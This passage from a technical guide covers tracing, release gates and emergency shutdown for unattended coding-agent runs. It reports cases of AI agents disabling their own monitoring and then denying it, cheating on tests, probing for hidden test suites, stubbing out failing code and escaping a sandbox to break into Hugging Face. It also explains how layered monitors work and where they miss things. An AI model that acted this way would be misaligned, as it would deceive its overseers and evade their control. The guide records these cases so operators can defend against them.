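The 2025 figures average 2.9%. At that rate, the company's six hours of overnight work would take about ten minutes longer, and at 8% about half an hour longer. Neither delay matters much overnight, but the figures are rough because they come from three runs per task in 2025 and five in 2026. In the 2026 test, compiling was 0.1% faster with a reduced version of AgentLoupe than with no recording, which must be chance, so a difference of one or two percentage points between tools means little. Neither group measured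 the slowdown with ten agents sharing a machine.

A bigger gap is that Bao and colleagues, as they acknowledge, haven't measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses real links. They tried it on two cases. A label that spreads too easily could end up on half the files on the machine and be useless for finding a cause.

The sandbox makes system-level recording harder. A microVM appears to the host's kernel as one program, so a recorder on the host can't follow the processes inside it. gVisor handles most system calls itself, so a recorder on the host misses those too. A recorder inside the guest can capture this activity, but code that takes over the guest's kernel can switch the recorder off. The recorder should send its events out immediately, so the company can compare them with the proxy's log, which the guest can't alter. If the proxy forwarded a connection that the guest's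 recorder never reported, the recorder has missed something or stopped working.

In the company's design, the harness also runs outside the sandbox, so a recorder in the guest can't capture the model's replies. To link the recorder's log to its own, the harness has to record each command's start time and process ID.

If the company can set up only one kind of recording at first, it should start with the harness, because only the harness can record the request and the approval. System-level recording adds the most for jobs that run long scripts or, like all 40 upgrades, install unfamiliar packages.

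### Reviewing 10,000 spans

Suppose each of the night's 10,000 tool calls produces one 20 kB span. Together the spans take up 200 MB, which costs almost nothing to store, but a person who spent ten seconds reading each one would need about 28 hours.

A person can still read the important spans, the 200 with outside effects, in about 33 minutes, and someone has to compare those effects with the outside services anyway. Simple rules can search the rest for refused actions, unfamiliar domains, reads outside the repository and jobs that ran much longer than the others.

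Reading one complete job each night, chosen at random, is also useful because the rules find only the problems that somebody thought of. Reading the job's 250 spans takes about 42 minutes. If four of the 40 jobs have a problem that the rules miss, one random job has a 10% chance of revealing it. Over 20 such nights, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Random reading is therefore better for finding recurring problems than for finding a single bad job.

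OpenAI has an AI agent do some of this reading. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, the triage agent looks up the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any network blocks. It then gives the security team its assessment of whether the activity was expected, was a harmless mistake or needs a closer look, and the team makes the decision. OpenAI gives no error rates for the triage agent. Because the agent starts only after the security software raises an alert, it can't find what that software missed.

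### Looking at the whole sequence

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Suppose an upgrade agent disables a failing test by marking it as unreliable, and by the end of the night has disabled 30 tests this way. Each edit is inside the project and easy to defend, but together the edits remove much of the evidence that the upgrade works.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar problem with an internal model that could work for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't predicted, and some of its steps looked acceptable on their own. OpenAI withdrew access and added a monitor that follows the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a user's limits. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. An overnight job would have to stay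 paused until morning, so the company running it should save the job's work before the pause.

By August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously monitored internal coding agents and other work it considered high-risk, but not all training and use of models with tools. The new system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered.

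A post of 29 October gave more detail. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* describe it, the system works in stages:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest in case they have missed something. Internal Codex traffic skips this stage and goes straight to the next.
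2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. If that model flags something, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the history with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI checks internal Codex sessions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up context. In an unattended job, one turn can last the whole job, so the first check might come after the staging deployment. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would help.

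The company in the example could copy stages 2 to 4. If it rents its model, it can't copy stage 1, because the classifiers in that stage need access to the model's internals. OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, but its announcement doesn't mention alerting customers, so an operator still needs its own review.

### What the detection figures leave open

OpenAI has published three results for its monitoring:

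| Test or incident | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past misbehaviour, July 2026 | The new safeguards caught "considerably more", and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity | The number of cases, the share caught and the false alarms |
| Replay of the Hugging Face incident, October 2026 | An alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, over 30 hours before the break-in | Whether the system would catch an incident that its designers hadn't studied |
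| Real escape through a gap in DNS filtering, September 2026 | A flag within 15 minutes, and a person looking at it three minutes later | How many other cases went unnoticed |

The July replay used what OpenAI calls a "small set" of cases, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so the comparison is loose. The Hugging Face replay tested a system that OpenAI had expanded because of that incident. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result, and that the monitors were not running in the evaluation where the incident began.

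The September case is the best evidence, since it was real and the training run was still under way, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. But one success doesn't give a detection rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its tests of the model's behaviour doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

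Even with this fast response, an upgrade agent that makes 250 calls in 90 minutes would make about 50 in the 18 minutes between the escape and the start of human review. A monitor of this kind can end a bad run early, but only the approval policy and the proxy can stop the first harmful request.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

At the end of each job, the agent writes a summary, such as "All 212 tests pass and the new version is on staging." This summary may be wrong. In Li's tests of duplicate requests, agents usually reported success even when they had caused a duplicate. An agent may have misread a result, or written its summary after the harness dropped the relevant output from its context.

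An agent may also make false statements about what it did. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring system during a coding task and then told its user that it hadn't, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The company should therefore keep its monitoring code and settings where no job can change them, and never treat an agent's word as proof that monitoring is on.

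The trace lets a reviewer check the summary piece by piece:

| Part of the summary | Better evidence | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The test program's exit code and the number of tests, compared with the previous version | The agent switched off 30 tests |
| "The new version" | The commit in the test span and the commit in the deployment span | The agent edited the code after testing it |
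| "Is on staging" | The deployment service's own list | The deployment failed or ran twice |

Many models also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can show a reviewer where to look, for example if the agent wrote "the tests are slow, so I'll skip them". But the text may leave out some of what influenced the agent's actions, and the reasons it includes may not be the real ones.

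The evidence from an agent's reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The results therefore show what the model can do when instructed, but don't show that it hides its reasoning during a library upgrade. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is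 progressively diminishing", quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

A reviewer can reasonably investigate a job because the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but shouldn't clear a job because the reasoning looks innocent. When the reasoning conflicts with the deployment service's records, the records are more reliable.

### Secrets and personal data in the record

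A complete record contains whatever the agent read. During the upgrades, this could include a password in an old settings file, customers' names in a test database and colleagues' comments on a ticket. Someone who breaks into the log could find secrets from all 40 services in one place.

System-level tools such as AgentSight and AgentLoupe add to this problem. They read the model's traffic in unencrypted form, so their records can contain the full text of prompts and replies. The company should protect such a recorder as carefully as its credential vault.

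The first defence is to record less text. Codex has a separate setting for including users' prompts in its logs, which OpenAI switches on in the configuration it published. The company could similarly divide each span in two:

- The outline has the times, identifiers, decisions, exit codes and a hash of the content. Most reviewers need only this.
- The content has the prompts, replies, file contents and command output. It goes into a separate encrypted store, and the store logs everyone who opens it.

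A filter should remove secrets before the content reaches the store. If the company runs the filter beside the vault, it can search for the exact values of the job's own tokens instead of relying on typical patterns.

### How long to keep the record, and what to leave out

The record should be kept for at least as long as a mistake can go unnoticed. If the new payment library miscalculates a monthly fee, customers may not complain until five or six weeks after the upgrade. A company that deletes everything after 30 days would have lost the evidence. It could instead keep the content for 90 days and the outlines for a year, for example. Ninety nights of content take up 18 GB, and a year of outlines takes up less than 4 GB at 1 kB per span. Disk space is therefore no reason to delete the record early, but the company shouldn't keep it forever because it contains personal data.

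The company can make old content unreadable without removing entries from the append-only log by encrypting each job's content with a separate key and destroying that key when the retention period ends. The outlines and their chain of hashes stay intact. If an investigation begins, the company has to hold off destroying the keys for the jobs involved.

Busy web services often keep only a random sample of their traces. For agents, this can break the links that make a trace useful. If the company kept a random 10% of all spans, the chance of keeping all six spans from job 12 would be 0.1^6, or one in a million. Keeping 10% of complete jobs would avoid broken traces but lose 36 of the 40 jobs.

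At 200 MB a night, the company doesn't need to sample what it stores. A company with a thousand times as many jobs would produce 200 GB a night and might have to. It should wait until each job has finished before deciding what to drop. It could then keep the record of every outside effect, refusal and approval, along with the full traces of failed or flagged jobs and of a random sample of successful ones. For the remaining jobs, it could drop the contents of routine file reads but keep a record that the agent opened a file and when.

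## Testing the agent's code before it is released

By morning, the 40 jobs have produced 40 pull requests. The traces show how each agent worked, but a run with a clean trace can still produce code that charges customers the wrong amount. The release gates have to catch such mistakes before anyone merges or deploys the code.

### The gates in order

The cheapest gates come first, so that a change that doesn't even compile never takes up a reviewer's time:

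| Gate | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build and type checks | Missing functions, text where a number belongs | Wrong values of the right type |
| 2. Existing tests | Changes to behaviour that somebody already tests | New behaviour and untested cases |
| 3. Tests the agent can't see or edit | Code that only fits the visible tests | Anything the test's writer didn't think of |
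| 4. Security and dependency scans | Known dangerous patterns, passwords in code, packages with published flaws | Missing rules about who may see or do what, new malicious packages |
| 5. Review by another model | Errors of logic in the changed lines | Misunderstandings it shares with the author |
| 6. Human review | A wrong goal, or a design the team doesn't want | Details in long changes |
| 7. Staging | Wrong settings, failures between services | Problems that need real customers or heavy traffic |
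| 8. Release to a small share of users | Failures that quickly show up in measurements | Rare errors, and errors nobody measures |

The jobs deploy the library upgrades to staging overnight, before a person reviews them. A fixed rule could allow each deployment only after the first four gates pass. The reviewer then has the staging results in the morning.

An agent's code can get past the first gates even if it confuses euros with cents. If a service sells a subscription for €20 and the new payment library expects cents, the code should pass 2000 to the library, but the agent's code passes 20. The type check accepts either value because both are whole numbers. The existing tests may also succeed if they replace the payment library with a stand-in that accepts any amount.

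An agent can run the checks in the first two gates itself while it works. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex worked for about 25 hours and wrote roughly 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. After each milestone, the agent ran type checks, tests, a build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), and had to fix any failure before moving on. These runs help the agent catch its mistakes early, but because the agent controls them, the company's build server has to repeat them in a clean environment before they count as gates.

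### Why the agent's own tests are weak evidence

The agent that misread the library's documentation might add this test:

```python
def test_subscription_price():
    request = build_payment(price_in_euros=20)
    assert request["amount"] == 20
```

If an agent writes both the code and its test, it can make the same mistake in both, and the test will pass. The passing test then shows only that the code does what the agent intended.

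*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case involving security. The model Kimi K3 had to rewrite a Java class that imports archives uploaded by users. It wrote its own test, found and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and expanded the test from 27 checks to 33. The code then passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The code let an uploaded file determine which kinds of object the program creates, which an attacker can exploit. Two other models wrote code that reads the same files safely.

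An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by returning the exact value that the test looks for. METR found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

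The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ for a library upgrade. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

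An operator has the same problem on a smaller scale. Knowing that 38 of 40 upgrades passed their tests means little until somebody knows how they passed.

### Tests the agent can't see or edit

The usual remedy is to take the tests out of the agent's hands. For the library upgrades, that could work like this:

1. Before the jobs start, a person or a separate agent writes tests from the task description and the library's documentation.
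2. The company freezes these tests and keeps them in a repository that the jobs' credentials can't reach.
3. When a job finishes, the gate copies only the files that the job was allowed to change into a fresh environment. It takes everything else, including the existing tests, from the main branch.
4. The gate builds the service, runs all the tests and compares the number that ran with the number for the previous version.
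5. If a hidden test fails, the agent learns which behaviour was wrong ("a €20 subscription must lead to a charge of €20") but doesn't see the test.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, described in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), does something close to step 3. It freezes its tests before a coding agent starts, and after a failure it gives the agent the results but not the tests. In the paper's example, the agent writes a logging function that handles ordinary messages correctly but keeps any line breaks in them, so an attacker could forge log entries. The frozen tests include that attack, but the paper notes that passing them establishes only the properties they test.

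Some upgrades will need changes to existing tests because the new library behaves differently. The agent can propose those edits in its pull request, but a person should approve them before the gate uses them.

Hiding the tests works only if the agent can't reach them. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The gate therefore has to treat the agent's code as hostile while the code runs, and prevent it from reading the tests or sending anything back except through step 5.

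Agents have also found answers in sources left open to them. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor audited solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's Git history or the web. When Cursor closed both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

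The score fell much less than you would expect from the 63%, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the answer. In real work, reusing a fix from the project's history can be good engineering. But an agent that searches the history for a fix will also find any test ever committed there, so hidden tests should never be committed to the service's repository.

Hidden tests also offer less protection when the agent can submit its code repeatedly. Even if the agent sees only "pass" or "fail", each result gives it some information, and after enough tries it may fit its code to tests it has never seen. The company could allow three submissions per job and save a few tests for the last one.

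### When tests reject correct work

A test can fail even when the code is correct. OpenAI audited two public benchmarks in 2026 and found many tests that reject correct solutions. People often quote the percentages from these audits without saying what they refer to.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed only 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified (27.6%), the ones that the model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each one:

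| Finding | Share of the 138 audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the 138 that were audited, but only 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. The true share for the whole benchmark could be higher than 16.4%, since nobody audited the other 362.

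One of these problems is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. The benchmark scores quoted for Mini-SWE-Agent, OpenHands and other systems may therefore be partly due to memorization.

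In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, after auditing the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public part. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigating agents and a researcher then confirmed 200 of these, or 27.4% of all 731 tasks. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's round figure of 30% lies between the two.

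Some faults in SWE-bench Pro let wrong code pass. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks was tests that cover too little to catch an incomplete fix, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI benefits when people blame a benchmark for its models' failures, but both sets of tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples it published.

The benchmark tests were often too strict because they were written to check one particular change. A company that writes hidden tests for 40 services can avoid this by testing what each service does. For example, a test can make a purchase and check the amount charged, whatever the agent has named its functions. When a hidden test fails in several upgrades that look right, somebody should check the test before sending the jobs back. Otherwise the agents may spend the next night changing correct code to pass a faulty test.

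### Security flaws that pass the tests

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the code that had contained it, at three sizes (a few functions, whole files, or a larger part of the project), and asked an agent to write that code again. The tasks described what the software should do but never mentioned security. The six models passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests in 25.1% of the tasks.

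A second benchmark, SecureVibeBench, gives a similar result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks.

Every task in these benchmarks involves a place in the code where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues chose their public cases partly for difficulty, so neither figure means that three-quarters of ordinary changes are insecure. But passing functional tests is clearly weak evidence of security, and payment code has more of these error-prone places than most code.

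The agents did best at checks that are part of careful programming anyway, such as making sure data fits into the memory set aside for it (34.3% secure). They did worst where the right behaviour depends on an unstated rule. Only 0.7% of their attempts kept private information private. A scanner can't supply such rules either, so the company should write them into the job description and the hidden tests, for example "card numbers must never appear in logs".

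A general reminder also helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 or 17 percentage points for two other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved. The reminder hardly changed how often the models completed the task. Even with it, most of the code still had the flaw.

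Agents are more likely to write insecure code in a project that already contains similar insecure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on identical tasks in two versions of the same repository, one where similar code was safe and one where it was unsafe. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code less often in the unsafe version, with an average gap of 35.4%. In 96 simpler tasks, where the other code belonged to separate web applications, the presence of unsafe applications lowered the share of correct and secure code by only 3.4% compared with having no other applications. The size of the effect in the 40 services is therefore hard to predict. If the services contain copies of an unsafe payment routine, the company should still fix them before the agents imitate them.

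Scanners are most useful for flaws with a recognisable form. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the checks but was insecure. In ten of them, the agent had written a password, token or key directly into the code. The surrounding login code often worked, so a reviewer could easily overlook the secret, but a scanner that searches for such strings has a good chance of finding it.

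### Review by another model

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that separates writing code from judging it. A planner turns a short request into a full specification, a generator builds it, and an evaluator tests the result. The engineer behind the system found that an agent usually rates its own work highly, even when a person can see that the quality is mediocre. The evaluator is also a language model and tends to grade generously too, but making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator criticise its own work.

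In the first version, the work went like this:

1. The generator picks one feature and proposes what it will build and how to test it.
2. The evaluator checks the proposal, and the two agree on a list of criteria before the generator writes any code. The list for one level editor had 27.
3. The generator builds the feature.
4. The evaluator operates the running application through a browser, as a user would, and also tests its interfaces and database.
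5. It scores the result for depth, function, design and code quality. If any score is below its limit, the feature fails, and the generator gets a detailed report.

Anthropic asked both this three-agent system and a single agent to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system's game was playable, though it was unpolished and cost over 20 times as much to make. A later version of the system, with a newer model, built a music program in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

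The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because it covers a single game program and the system also had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then judged them minor and approved the work. After several rounds of corrections to its instructions, it still missed bugs deep inside the application. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth the cost only for tasks the generator can't do reliably alone.

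Sun and colleagues offer better evidence that a separate review can help. They asked agents to review insecure code that the agents had just written, and on average the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. All of the code had a known flaw, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms about good code.

The company could have a different model review the agent's code, giving it the task description and the changed code but not the agent's explanations. Different models miss different things at least some of the time. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best single model solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, while 198 tasks were solved securely by at least one of the six models.

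### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, two others saw only the changes and had to look for reasons the code was wrong.

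Bun's existing tests served as the main gate. They suited the job unusually well:

- People had built up the suite over years of work on the original program, so the agents couldn't carry their misunderstandings of the new code into it.
- The tests are in TypeScript and check what Bun does, so they work whichever language Bun is in.
- There are a great many of them. On one version of Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million individual checks in 60,624 tests.

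Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms. The agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that the tests were running. He also caught the agents replacing functions that had errors with empty ones when he asked them to get the code to compile. They wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it.

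The new version still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Each had got past about a million checks and two reviewing agents. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. The line always runs in Zig, but in Rust it is left out of the version that users receive. Another came from a placeholder number that cut the number of file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

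Bun's team treated merging and releasing as separate steps. After the merge on 14 May, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began testing the new code continuously with random input. Claude Code switched to the new version on 17 June. In July, Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in a copy of Claude Code, while Bun's latest regular release was still 1.3.14. Other users could get the new version only by choosing the preview channel.

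The port shows that a strong existing test suite can make a huge change manageable, but not that agents can safely make such a change without one. A port also has a clearer definition of success than a new feature, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, so this wasn't an unattended run. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The count of 19 regressions includes only those found by July.

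### What happens to human review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
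| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output roughly doubled, but so did the number of pull requests per reviewer. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is limited because people undo a change only when somebody notices a fault, and the rapid growth in new pull requests could have hidden a rise in faults. He and colleagues point out that none of their measures covers outages, undiscovered defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. They studied one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and estimate that AI itself increased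 output about 1.5 times.

Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may depend on a few very active people. Among the highly automated contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis followed the same projects throughout.

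The evidence is less clear on whether maintainers would accept an agent's changes once the tests pass. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's on average, though those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. He et al. cite other studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. These studies compare all pull requests, whether or not they passed the tests, and agents may get easier tasks, so the results don't show how many passing changes maintainers would reject.

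If reviewing each upgrade took 15 minutes (an illustrative figure), the company would have ten hours of review to do in one morning. Because the 40 changes should be nearly alike, a reviewer could study the first one closely and then look mainly at how each of the others differs from it. The first review has to be good, since a mistake the reviewer accepts there may be accepted in all 40 changes.

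### Staging and gradual release

Staging runs the upgraded service alongside the other services, which can reveal a missing setting or a message that another service can't read. For payments, the company should connect staging to the payment provider's test system and check the amount it receives. The mistake with cents would show up there as a charge of €0.20 for a €20 subscription.

After that, the new version can go to a small share of real users:

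1. The new version handles 1% of payments, and the old one handles the rest.
2. A monitoring program compares the two groups, for example by their error rates and average charges.
3. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the release system automatically sends all traffic back to the old version.
4. Otherwise the share grows in steps, perhaps to 10%, 50% and 100%.

If a company processes 10,000 payments a day (an illustrative figure), releasing a bad version to 1% of customers for half an hour exposes about two of them, compared with about 208 if the company had released it to everyone. With the mistake in cents, every payment still goes through and the error rate looks perfect, so the company has to check the size of the charges to find the problem.

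Releasing a new version to a small group of customers first often misses rare faults. If the version miscalculates one payment in 1,000, the first 100 payments have only about a 10% chance of including a wrong amount. Some faults also take weeks to appear, such as an error in a monthly fee. A rollback restores the old code, but any wrong charges that customers have already paid have to be corrected separately.

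### How many wrong changes get through

Suppose 4 of the 40 upgrades are wrong, and the gates together catch 80% of wrong changes without rejecting any good ones (illustrative figures):

- Wrong changes that pass, on average: 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.
- Changes that the company accepts: 36 + 0.8 = 36.8.
- Share of accepted changes that are wrong: 0.8 / 36.8, or about 2%.

It is tempting to add a second set of gates that also catches 80%, and to conclude that only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong changes now get through. That is true only if the second set is just as good at catching the mistakes that the first set missed. Suppose instead that 15% of wrong changes contain a mistake that no gate can recognise, perhaps because everyone relied on the same misleading migration guide. Each set still catches 80% of all wrong changes, but adding more of them now helps much less:

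| Sets of gates | Wrong changes that pass, if misses are independent | Wrong changes that pass, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

However many sets the company adds, the average can't fall below 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

Results from the security benchmark suggest that models share blind spots. The six models wrote working and secure code in 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, all six would have failed together on about 24% of tasks, but they did so on 56%. The benchmark tested models on writing code, and a model may notice more when reviewing it, as Sun and colleagues found. But some tasks were clearly hard for all six, so a second model of the same general kind can't be relied on to catch what the first one misses.

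A new check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the existing ones. A second model that reads the same migration guide may well repeat the first model's mistake about cents. The payment provider's test system doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the guide, so the company should add a test against it before paying for another reviewer.

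## Stopping a run, undoing its effects and investigating it

Suppose that at four in the morning, the payment provider's test system records several upgraded services charging €0.20 for €20 subscriptions. The mistake about cents got past the earlier gates, 23 of the 40 jobs have already deployed their upgrades to staging, and everyone at the company is asleep. The run has to stop by itself and leave enough evidence for people to find out in the morning what it did.

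### Conditions that stop a run

Some signals should end one job. Others should end the whole run, because a problem that turns up in several jobs probably has a shared cause. The company could set limits like these (illustrative figures):

| Signal | Stop the job | Stop the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $15 over all attempts | $400 in total |
| Time | 2 hours per attempt | 8 hours after the start |
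| Repeated failures | The same check fails five times in a row | Three jobs fail the same check |
| Refused actions | Three in a row, or ten in total | Three jobs try the same forbidden action |
| Wrong results on staging | One wrong charge | Wrong charges from two services |

A limit on repeated failures stops few runs that would have succeeded, because an agent that is badly stuck rarely recovers. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ended a run when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. When they restarted 50 of these runs from the point of failure and asked the agent to try a different approach, only four succeeded.

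Stuck agents can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so an agent upgrading a library is much less likely to behave this way. The result is still a good reason to limit a stuck agent's time.

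The job description should also give the agent an acceptable way to fail, with an instruction such as "If you can't finish the upgrade within these limits, explain why and stop." OpenAI has expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

### The order of shutdown

When the run reaches a limit, the shutdown could go like this:

1. Halt the queue, including retries and scheduled jobs.
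2. Revoke the run's credentials, both at the proxy and at the services that issued them.
3. Cut off the sandboxes' network access, freeze them, save a snapshot of each one and then end them.
4. Preserve the record. Copy the session logs and the proxy's logs, note which versions of the model, harness and memory the jobs used, and suspend any automatic deletion.
5. List the outside effects, using both the logs and the outside services' own records.
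6. Reverse what can be reversed, and tell the people affected.
7. Find the cause and decide whether to resume.

The company stops the queue before it ends the workers. Otherwise, the workers' heartbeats would stop, their leases on the jobs would expire, and the queue would assign the jobs to other workers, which would request new credentials and continue the work.

Revoking the credentials also stops processes that people forget to end. But an agent whose push fails may look for another credential, as some did in Lim and Neo's study, so step 3 should follow within seconds.

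A program outside the sandboxes can carry out the first four steps without waking anyone. The others need human judgment and can usually wait until morning. The company should rehearse the shutdown with harmless jobs and measure how long the proxy keeps accepting requests after the stop signal.

A request the proxy has already forwarded may still take effect after the company makes its list, so someone should check the deployment service again later.

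### Why ending one process is not enough

An agent can start other agents, leave a script running in the background, schedule a task or create a server. A branch it pushes can start an automated build on another machine. Any of these may continue after the agent's own process ends.

OpenAI's clean-up after the Hugging Face attack shows how much agents can leave behind. Early on 20 July, staff shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

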